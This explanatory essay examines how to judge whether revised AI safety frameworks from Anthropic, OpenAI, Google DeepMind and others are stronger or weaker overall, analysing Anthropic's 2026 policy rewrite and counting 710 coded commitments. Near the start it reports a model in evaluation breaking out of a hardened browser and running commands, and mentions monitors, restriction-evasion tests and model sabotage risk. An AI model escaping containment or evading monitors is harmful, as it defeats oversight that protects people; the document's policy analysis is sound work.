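# Judging whether a revised AI safety framework is stronger or weaker overall

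## Safety frameworks, their revisions, and what a net verdict claims

An AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks concern catastrophes rather than everyday misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

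Most frameworks are built on conditional promises, in which the developer commits to taking a certain step if a model can do a certain thing. A capability threshold is the level of ability that calls for the step. The trigger is the event that makes the promise apply, usually a model reaching the threshold. The step is a safeguard, meaning any measure intended to reduce risk, such as a filter against misuse, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), a further test, a published report or a pause. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, all twelve published frameworks describe safeguards on release, eleven cover the security of weights, nine set capability thresholds and eight state conditions for halting development.

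OpenAI's promise about cyberattacks shows how the parts fit together. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can, with no human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

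No model triggered this for almost sixteen months. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

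OpenAI then trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, added monitors that can stop unauthorized actions, and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. In a set of tests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model on September 3 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

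### Who publishes frameworks, and how often they change

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version that could be found of the twelve developers' frameworks, up to the summer of 2026. The pace of revision varies widely.

| Developer | Versions | First | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | September 2023 | July 2026 |
| xAI | 5 | February 2025 | June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | May 2024 | April 2026 |
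| OpenAI | 2 | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| Naver | 2 | June 2024 | July 2026 |
| Meta | 2 | February 2025 | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | 2 | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, NVIDIA | 1 each | July 2024 to February 2025 | – |

Anthropic published five of its framework's nine versions between late February and early July 2026, ending with version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version numbers understate how often frameworks change, because developers also replaced nine files without giving the new text a new label. In one of these replacements, in March 2025, Meta narrowed the range of models that its whole framework covers. A developer's policy can also span more than one document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to match new legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.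 A commitment that disappears from one document may therefore have moved to another.

Many edits to a safety framework are immaterial. Zhu identifies the material ones by their effect on commitments, which are statements in which a developer binds itself to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, when it applies, whom it binds, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Renumbering a section does none of these. Microsoft made a material change when it loosened its schedule for discussing improvements to its framework from "every six months" to "at least every twelve months". Meta also made one when it changed its rule for models at its "high" risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

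A revision usually makes many such changes, and they rarely all strengthen or all weaken the framework. A net verdict is a single judgement that the revision as a whole made the framework stronger or weaker. Assessments of OpenAI's April 2025 revision differed widely. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI advertised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. An outside critic, in the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". Zhu counted individual commitments and gave no overall grade, finding 30 weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, two strengthened and ten added.

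### Why the text does not settle the matter

A hypothetical revision with only two changes is enough to produce the same disagreement. Suppose version 1 of a framework commits the developer to pause training any model that can automate AI research until the model's weights are safe from theft by a foreign state. Version 2 drops that commitment and adds a requirement to vet customers before offering them any model that can carry out cyberattacks unaided.

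One reader thinks the framework is now stronger. She expects models capable of such attacks within the year, and she never believed that the developer would stop a training run. A second reader thinks it is weaker. He considers automated research a much greater danger, and he believes the developer's staff would have insisted on the pause and that the company would have vetted its customers anyway for fear of lawsuits. Both have read the framework correctly. They would have had no reason to disagree if version 2 had added the vetting and kept the pause, but revisions seldom add commitments without weakening or removing others.

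The two readers disagree over three estimates that the document doesn't contain, and most judgements of real revisions depend on the same three. Binding force is how much a commitment raises the chance that its safeguard is in place when the trigger comes. The severity weight of a change reflects the harm at stake in the risk it covers. The timing weight reflects the chance that the change's trigger comes while the commitment is still in force.

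### Three claims in one phrase

Agreement on all three weights would still leave an ambiguity, because "weaker overall" can express at least three different claims.

Calling a revised framework weaker overall can mean that its text demands less. It permits the developer to do things the old version ruled out, and these matter more than the things it newly rules out. This is a claim about a document, so a careful reader can check much of it.

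Calling a revised framework weaker overall can mean that expected harm (the sum of possible harms, each multiplied by its probability) is higher with the new framework than it would otherwise have been. This is a forecast about the world, so the framework's wording matters only to the extent that it changes what people do.

Or it can mean that the developer is less constrained. If a safeguard proves expensive, the company can skip it with fewer broken promises, less protest from staff, and less lost trust or legal trouble. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's February 2026 revision, complains that the company had broken promises on which many people relied when making important decisions. That complaint is largely about weaker constraints, and it could be entirely fair even if the new policy turned out to prevent more harm than the old one.

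A small change from October 2024 pulls the claims apart. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. Version 2.0 made it every six. On the page where it logs its revisions, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, that the extra days had allowed its teams to produce better tests, and that the longer interval would avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". (Elicitation is the work of drawing out everything a model can do, so that a test does not underrate it.)

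The text plainly demands less. It also constrains the developer less, since any employee can check a calendar date, and this one was binding enough that Anthropic admitted missing it by three days. It is much less clear whether expected harm rose. A poor test that misses a dangerous ability may be worse than a good test that comes later. But a model can improve a good deal in the additional three months, and the benefit of three more days is weak evidence that three more months were necessary. Anthropic's explanation, if correct, would rebut the claim that expected harm rose, but not the claims that the text demands less and that the developer is less constrained.

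A text can also get shorter without any safeguard being lost. Anthropic keeps a public list of safety goals alongside its policy. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that would be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal on October 6, almost three months early, and removed it from the list on October 19. Someone comparing the two lists would find a commitment missing, even though the safeguard it promised now exists.

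The constraint on a developer can tighten even when its framework doesn't change. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches, which gives employees more channels for raising them and a way to ask informally whether something is a breach. The policy adds no tests or filters to the framework, but it makes the existing commitments harder to quietly ignore.

### Weaker than what?

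Every verdict also needs a baseline to compare the new version against. Three are in common use, though people seldom say which one they mean.

The simplest baseline for judging a revised framework is the old text as written. Another is the old text as the developer would have followed it, which may be much weaker than the text itself. The most demanding baseline is the best text the developer could have adopted instead.

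The first two can give opposite answers about one change. Imagine a developer whose policy calls for tests every three months but whose overstretched staff manage one every eight. It revises the policy to require tests every six months and hires enough people to keep to that. Compared with the old text, the gap between tests has doubled, from three months to six. Compared with what was going to happen, it has shrunk from eight months to six. The revision is weaker on one baseline and stronger on the other, and both comparisons are sound. (This defence would not have helped Anthropic in 2024. A company that runs three days late on a three-month schedule and then moves to six months has loosened its testing schedule on either baseline.)

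The second baseline is hard to apply because someone has to work out what the developer would have done. The Astra episode is about as good a record as exists, and even that is hard to interpret. Taken strictly, "halt further development" means that all work on the model stops. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter controls while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. This was not necessarily a breach. OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was over the threshold, and the framework calls for a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which it could argue it was already doing. But the commitment, as OpenAI followed it, restricted development less than its plainest reading suggests.

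In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Suppose the new version replaced the halt with a requirement that OpenAI pause any work that falls short of the stricter controls and let an outside body check that it had done so. That would be weaker than a strict reading of the old text, but it would make the company's practice as of August 2026 an obligation and add a check on it.

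OpenAI's 2025 revision also made its commitments depend on what rivals do. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Zhu describes the clause more narrowly, as permission to adjust safeguards when another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Under either description, the new text requires less of OpenAI than the old text did. How much was lost in practice depends on whether OpenAI would have kept to the old rule while losing customers to a competitor, which nobody outside the company can say with much confidence.

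Both baselines can be gamed, or at least reward the wrong behavior. If critics compare a revision only with the old text, a developer that promised a lot and later trimmed its promises looks worse than one that never promised anything. If they compare it only with likely conduct, a developer can neglect a commitment for a year and then get credit for replacing it with a modest one that it keeps. The second danger seems more serious, because past neglect becomes an excuse for asking less of the developer.

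The third baseline avoids both problems, but it doesn't measure change. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework, Anthropic's, got 34%, and the median was 18%. A developer that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. A revision that lifted a framework from 18% to 30% would therefore still leave it 24 points short of what other companies had shown to be possible. "Could have done better" is a fair criticism, and often the most useful one, but it is not evidence that anything got weaker. The critic who called OpenAI's 2025 version both "clearly better" and "totally inadequate" was being consistent, because the two judgments use different baselines.

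### Who wants a single verdict

Journalists need a net verdict because they have little space. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) was 83 words long. Many readers will take a headline like that as a claim about danger, though it reports a claim about commitments.

Regulators can use a verdict to decide whether a developer still meets its legal duties, now that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. For that, they need to know what the text requires. They can also use a verdict to find gaps that call for new rules, as Stelling and colleagues mention. In that case they need to know the expected harm, and a framework that became longer and stricter on minor risks would not be a reason to forgo new rules.

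Some of a developer's staff took the job, or stayed in it, partly because of what the company had promised. A verdict helps them decide whether to leave, to object, or to file a report when a deadline slips. They mostly want to know whether the company will still keep its promises when doing so becomes expensive.

Rival developers read each other's frameworks closely. In footnotes to its 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its new reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. A revision widely judged to be stronger makes it harder for competitors to argue that the stricter practice is unworkable, while one judged to be weaker gives them a precedent for dropping commitments they find burdensome. Several frameworks already measure risk relative to what competitors do, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could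 let standards fall across the industry. A mistaken verdict of "weaker" could therefore cause some of the same damage as a real weakening.

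## One revision judged both ways: Anthropic's policy of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. The company presented the new policy as an improvement. TIME reported the same day that Anthropic was dropping the old policy's central pledge (summarized in Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). Anyone can compare the two versions, which are both public and about twenty pages long.

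Under version 2.2, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each stricter than the one below. When a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to move up to the level required at that threshold. ASL-3, the highest level it had defined in detail, combines strong filters against misuse with protection of model weights from criminals and most other non-state thieves. Anthropic has applied it since May 2025.

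Version 3.0 lists safeguards in a table, with one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several measures that Anthropic required of itself in version 2.2 now appear only as recommendations to the industry.

### What Anthropic took out and put in

| Direction | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
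|---|---|---|
| Loss | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Loss | Security against theft by states, once AI dramatically speeds up AI research | Recommendation to the industry |
| Loss | Escalating safety levels for future models | Safety levels only for safeguards already in place |
| Loss | Affirmative case that misalignment risks are acceptable, once a model can replace a junior researcher | Recommendation to the industry, at a higher threshold |
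| Loss | Continuing assessment of cyberattack abilities | None |
| Loss | Notice to the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 safeguards | None |
| Loss | Drills for security incidents, severe jailbreaks and training pauses | None |
| Gain | Summaries of capability and safeguards reports at release | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Gain | Periodic notes on planned safeguards | Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals and public grading |
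| Gain | None | Significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard at similar cost |
| Gain | None | Separate risk category for sabotage by models |
| Gain | Input from outside experts | Published outside review of heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models |
| Gain | Report summaries for most staff | Unredacted Risk Reports for regular-clearance staff |
| Disputed | Two thresholds for automated AI research | One threshold, at the higher level |
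| Disputed | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together | Chemical and biological weapons only, split into novel and non-novel |
| Disputed | Assessment before release, model by model | Reports by the calendar, with a published discussion of any much stronger new model |

The largest loss is the public commitment, stated at the start of version 2.2, not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A later section set out what Anthropic had to do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. Anthropic could use quicker measures if they gave the same assurance. If none did, it had to withdraw the model from customers and substitute a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights. It also could not train anything as capable until the security standard was in place.

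In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. One is when it has a clear lead over every competitor in building a highly capable model. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are as good. Readers dispute how firm the old promise was, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer reached the same threshold. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organization GovAI say Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if rivals didn't follow, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do or if it is well ahead.

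The change to security follows the same pattern. For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development, the old text required at least enough security to stop states from stealing its weights. In version 3.0 the equivalent standard, Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, appears only in the industry column. Anthropic itself commits to "moonshot" research on unusual ways of reaching very high security, but does not promise to reach it.

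GovAI's list of changes leaves out two of the smaller losses. Anthropic no longer commits to notifying the US government when a model needs stronger protection, or to running drills for emergencies, including a pause in training. A company that has never rehearsed a pause will probably find it harder to carry one out.

Most of the gains concern disclosure. A Risk Report must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that poses significant additional risk, including those Anthropic uses for large-scale autonomous research. It must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because competitors would create the danger anyway, the report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what the company has done to press for regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that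 Anthropic consults on policy changes, must then approve the report themselves.

Anthropic states that the Roadmap's goals are not hard commitments. The promise to match competitors' safeguards sounds firmer, but Anthropic adds that it won't necessarily delay anything to keep it. So the most important provisions lost are limits on what Anthropic may build or release, while nearly all of those gained are duties to explain what it has built or released. Readers will consider this a fair exchange if they think publicity restrains companies, but will see almost no gain if they think only prohibitions do.

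### Changes that could count either way

Version 2.2 had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It reached the higher one if it could produce two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Anthropic estimated that pace at a 35-fold yearly increase in effective training compute, a measure that combines computing power with efficiency gains, so two years of progress would be a 35 × 35, or roughly thousandfold, increase. Version 3.0 keeps only the higher threshold.

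That looks like a loss, since the remaining commitments now apply only once a model is much more capable, but the lower threshold had become hard to use. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The new sabotage category also fills part of the gap. It applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that have only "moderate" capacity for acting alone and for deception. Such a model could plausibly arrive well before one that doubles the pace of AI progress. However, Anthropic would then only have to describe the risk, whatever its level, whereas the old lower threshold required it to argue that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

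The weapons categories are harder to score. The old thresholds depended on whether a model helped people with basic technical training or state programs with moderate resources. The new ones depend partly on the weapon, and the upper threshold covers novel agents that could do far more damage than COVID-19. That is clearer but narrower, since a model that only helped a state program produce a known agent faster could have met the old upper threshold but would not meet the new one. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation. GovAI guesses that Anthropic no longer considers them likely to cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic is right, dropping them weakened the policy very little.

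The revision also changed when models are scrutinized. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to assess a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of other improvements had accumulated, and to share the decision with its board before releasing the model. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports on a fixed cycle instead. These cover the whole company, so they can catch a danger that no single model presents. But Anthropic can now release a model between reports with only a published discussion of how it changes the previous analysis.

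### The verdicts

In its announcement, Anthropic defends the new version as one that "amplifies what worked about the previous RSP" and replaces demands that a single developer might never be able to meet. The company gives three reasons why the old structure was failing at the higher levels: tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had lost interest in safety regulation, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models pass most of the quick knowledge tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. It also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were too ambiguous to show that the risk is high.

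Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, is more enthusiastic about it than the announcement, and he bases his judgment on how goals work inside a company. He favors nearly all of the changes and had pushed for them for about a year. In his account, ASL-3 was a useful goal because it was difficult but achievable, and it got many busy teams to cooperate on filters that none of them would have made their top priority. He says the higher levels were so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work or keep improving security a little at a time. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could also have forced Anthropic to stop, so everyone involved had a reason not to reach that conclusion. Karnofsky doesn't believe that the company made an unreasonable decision under this pressure, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

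Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer look. They prefer an open admission of limits to a promise that the company would not keep, and they think the Roadmap and Risk Reports partly make up for the loss of the commitment. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they considered that loss less serious than other people did.

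They didn't withdraw their objections, though. They argue that a pause would have been a credible alarm, and that a report concluding that risk is unacceptably high while defending deployment would not cause the same stir. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It could easily have made further commitments, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level.

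Critics who called the revision a retreat did so because it abandoned the earlier promise. Futurism reported that Anthropic had dropped its "core safety commitment" and might be following OpenAI away from its founding principles. It quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment and told the commenter to hold the company to it. For this critic, the quality of the replacement hardly matters, because staff had vouched for the old text and people relied on it as a result.

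Chris Painter, policy director at METR, had reviewed an early draft of the policy. He told TIME, in a comment reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), that Anthropic believes it must move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk are falling behind capabilities. The comment is a bleak diagnosis of Anthropic's situation rather than a judgment of the policy, though people have read it as criticism. Triage can be the right response to an emergency, even if needing it is a sign that things have gone badly.

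### One list of changes, several ways to weigh it

The commentators mostly agree on what changed but disagree about how much each change counts. GovAI notes that Karnofsky called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in the new version, and the headlines reported that move too. Slashdot's digest of the critical TIME story also mentions the Risk Reports and Roadmaps. GovAI reversed its leaning without removing anything from its list of losses. A reader choosing between these judgments has to examine the reasons given for weighting the changes differently.

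Some of those reasons are weaker than they look. To show how demanding the old policy had become, Anthropic cites RAND's finding that Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic moved into the industry column was roughly Security Level 4. The old text did allow that something higher might prove necessary, so the example has some relevance, but it doesn't show that Level 4 was out of reach. Karnofsky makes a better argument, though it is a forecast that outsiders can't easily check. He claims that even ordinary protection against states would take longer than Anthropic is likely to have, unless it stopped or nearly stopped developing models.

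GovAI's main argument has a gap as well. Williams and Freund consider whether Anthropic should have kept the pause commitment and honored it, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it and added other measures. They prefer the last option, but they omit a fourth, which was to keep the commitment and its escape clause and also add the Risk Reports and Roadmap. If that was feasible, the gains are real but don't justify the losses.

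Karnofsky answers that the Roadmap was incompatible with the old policy, because teams can't organize their work around achievable and unachievable goals at once. He concedes that Risk Reports conflicted with it less, though he expects that the threat of a forced pause would have distorted them. The record supports his concession more than his worry, since Anthropic could evidently write such reports under the old policy. It published a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, while version 2.2 was still in force, and it describes a safeguards report from May 2025 as an early form of the Risk Report. It is harder to know whether such reports would have stayed candid as models approached the upper thresholds.

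The Risk Reports count in favor of version 3.0 over the old text, however Anthropic came to adopt them. They count for much less if the baseline is the best policy Anthropic could have written, since it could probably have introduced the reports without giving up the pause.

### A verdict with conditions

GovAI's authors lean toward a favorable view of the revision but do not declare it stronger. They write that whether it turns out net positive depends on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react. They hope competitors will adopt their own Risk Reports and Roadmaps, but fear that competitors will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

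A conditional verdict suits a revision like this one. Many of the gains are promises to publish documents, which can't be judged until they exist. The text would permit a perfunctory Risk Report. Karnofsky accepts this, and expects comparison between companies to keep the quality up. The effect on rivals could easily outweigh everything Anthropic does itself, because a dozen developers have frameworks and many modeled theirs on Anthropic's, but that effect can't be judged from the text.

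The drawback of a conditional verdict is that it can stay open forever. Williams and Freund set no date and don't specify what would count as good implementation or a bad reaction. A more useful verdict might be that the revision was a net gain if, within a year, Anthropic had published its reports on schedule with at least one full outside review, and no major rival had dropped a halt condition without adding disclosure. People could still dispute those tests, but they would know when to check and what would change the verdict. A regulator or an employee who has to act sooner would need a provisional verdict.

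### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

The changelog in Anthropic's version 3.4 lists what changed in each of the four revisions that followed.

Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Under the current wording, the company "would strongly consider" a pause outside the two competitor scenarios. This restores little of what version 3.0 removed, since Anthropic could always choose to pause. Version 3.1 also clarified that the threshold for automated research means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity.

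Version 3.2, from later that month, is the easiest to judge because Anthropic added to the policy and removed nothing. The revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, and it required regular briefings for the Trust.

In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It lowered the required harm from "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse, which widens the category. But a model must now be able to replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit, which probably narrows the category again.

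Version 3.4, in July, was mixed. Anthropic must now disclose, at a high level, when it has redacted a public Risk Report. But it partly reversed a gain from February. Fully unredacted reports now go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, who get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some details. It also specified that a steady overall pace of AI progress doesn't meet the automated research threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may continue as it is. This still excludes a case that a reader of version 3.0 might have included.

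None of the parties appears to have published a new verdict in response. GovAI logged one update, on March 17, before version 3.1, which added a mention of the promise to match competitors. The parties had little reason to change their verdicts, because the later versions did not alter the promise to pause.

Later events bear more directly on GovAI's two conditions. The early record on implementation is fairly good. By April 2, Anthropic had launched its moonshot security projects and finished an internal study of how its data retention policies could better support its safeguards. Launching the projects was an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed targets. Building an automated system to find ways around its weapons filters was a harder goal, and Anthropic expressed only "moderate confidence" of success when it set it. It completed the system in October and checked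 the result against bug bounties run from April to September.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is detailed. The argument about misaligned models alone takes up about sixty pages, and another part lists the changes to the policy since the previous report. The report also includes a review of the misalignment argument by Claude, which adds scrutiny but isn't independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

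There is less evidence on rivals. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Naver published new versions of their frameworks between April and July. These dates are consistent with both GovAI's fear and its hope, but don't show that Anthropic's example influenced any of the four.

Anthropic's conduct also complicated the argument about pausing. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but that developers needed to slow down. On November 30, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that it considered its automated research threshold met (Zinner, 2026,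 *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

Defenders of version 3.0 can fairly point out that Anthropic paused general release without having made a general promise to do so. But that pause is narrower than the old commitment, which also covered training. And if Anthropic resumes releases before its safeguards have caught up, critics will have no general promise to hold it to.

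## Counting every change as equal

The simplest way to judge a revision is to count every change equally. A reader lists the changes, counts those that strengthen the framework and those that weaken it, and goes with the larger number. She doesn't have to decide whether a pause in training matters more than a public report, the question that divided readers of Anthropic's version 3.0, so two people with quite different worries about AI should arrive at the same count.

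They will do so only if they start from the same list, and drawing up that list takes much of the judgement that the rule was meant to avoid. Zhu has compiled the fullest list, so it best shows how the rule works.

### A list of 710 commitments

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the newer one and coded the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Commitments that appear only in the newer version are coded as added. The full list has 710 entries, which include descriptions of a developer's standing practices as well as explicit promises.

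In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reached the threshold for automated AI research if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0, a model reaches it if it "has been used" to speed up progress substantially compared with "historical rates". Zhu codes this change as weakened because version 3.0 drops the 2x figure. Dropping "can" may matter more, since a model that could accelerate research but has not yet done so no longer seems to qualify.

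Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one developer is left out.

The coding deserves some scrutiny because language models did much of it. Anthropic's Claude made a first pass, then Zhu reviewed 244 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, changing one. Claude then coded the whole list three more times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the codes for what happened to each commitment, the repeat runs agreed with one another at 0.90 to 0.91. Zhu re-examined all 249 entries on which any run had disagreed with the existing codes. Two other Claude models also coded a sample of fifty entries and agreed with Zhu at 0.92. They found slightly less weakening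 in the sample, 77% and 78% compared with Zhu's 85%.

No second human coded anything independently, which Zhu calls the study's most consequential limitation. The models also followed Zhu's codebook, so their agreement shows that different readers can apply the rules consistently. It can't show that the rules are the right ones for a net verdict. (Every model came from Anthropic, one of the developers under examination. Since Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230 losses, this at least doesn't look like favouritism.)

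### What happens when additions count

The 75% figure excludes 173 added commitments. That is appropriate for Zhu's question, which is what happened to the promises developers had already made, but not for judging the net change, because it counts removed commitments as losses and ignores added ones.

If each addition counts as a gain, the share of changes counted as weakened falls from 75% to 48%. The table shows the effect on each revision. "Weakened" includes removed and relocated commitments.

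| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Majority without additions | Majority with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | Weaker | Weaker, 47 to 32 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | Weaker | Weaker, 56 to 30 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | Weaker | Weaker, 30 to 12 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | Weaker | Weaker, 17 to 15 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | Stronger | Stronger, 21 to 6 |
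| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | Stronger | Stronger, 70 to 11 |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | Weaker | **Stronger, 12 to 9** |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | Weaker | **Stronger, 13 to 11** |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Weaker | Weaker, 1 to 0 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | Weaker | **Tie, 17 to 17** |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Stronger | Stronger, 8 to 1 |
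| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | Weaker | Weaker, 24 to 20 |
| All twelve | 230 | 77 | 173 | Weaker | **Stronger, 250 to 230** |

(The 77 strengthenings in Zhu's table don't quite match the total of 306 changes in the text, which implies 76. The stray entry belongs to DeepMind's version 3.0 and alters none of these results.)

If additions are left out, nine revisions come out weaker and three stronger. Counting them changes the totals to six weaker, five stronger and one tied. Microsoft and Naver move from weaker to stronger, but Naver's result is doubtful. Its 2024 framework is public in English only as a summary page, so some of Naver's nine apparent additions may already have been in the full policy. If two of them were, Naver would also be tied.

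The overall majority for "stronger" is no more robust, because it depends entirely on Meta's revision, whose 57 additions are a third of the total. Without that revision, weakenings lead again, with 55% of the remaining changes. Anthropic's version 3.0, by contrast, is weaker on balance under either treatment. Only nine of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 were kept without a material change, and the 26 additions are too few to offset the changes to the rest.

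Another way to treat additions and removals alike is to leave both out and count only changes to commitments that survived in some form. Zhu gives this breakdown for the eight revisions that developers explained in a published account. In those, developers weakened 148 commitments and strengthened 54, so 73% of the changes were weakenings. They also added 151 commitments while removing or relocating 39, so the frameworks grew longer even as most changes to surviving commitments weakened them. The weakenings matter most to someone who relied on a particular old commitment, but assessing everything a developer must do requires counting the new commitments too.

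### Choices that look like bookkeeping

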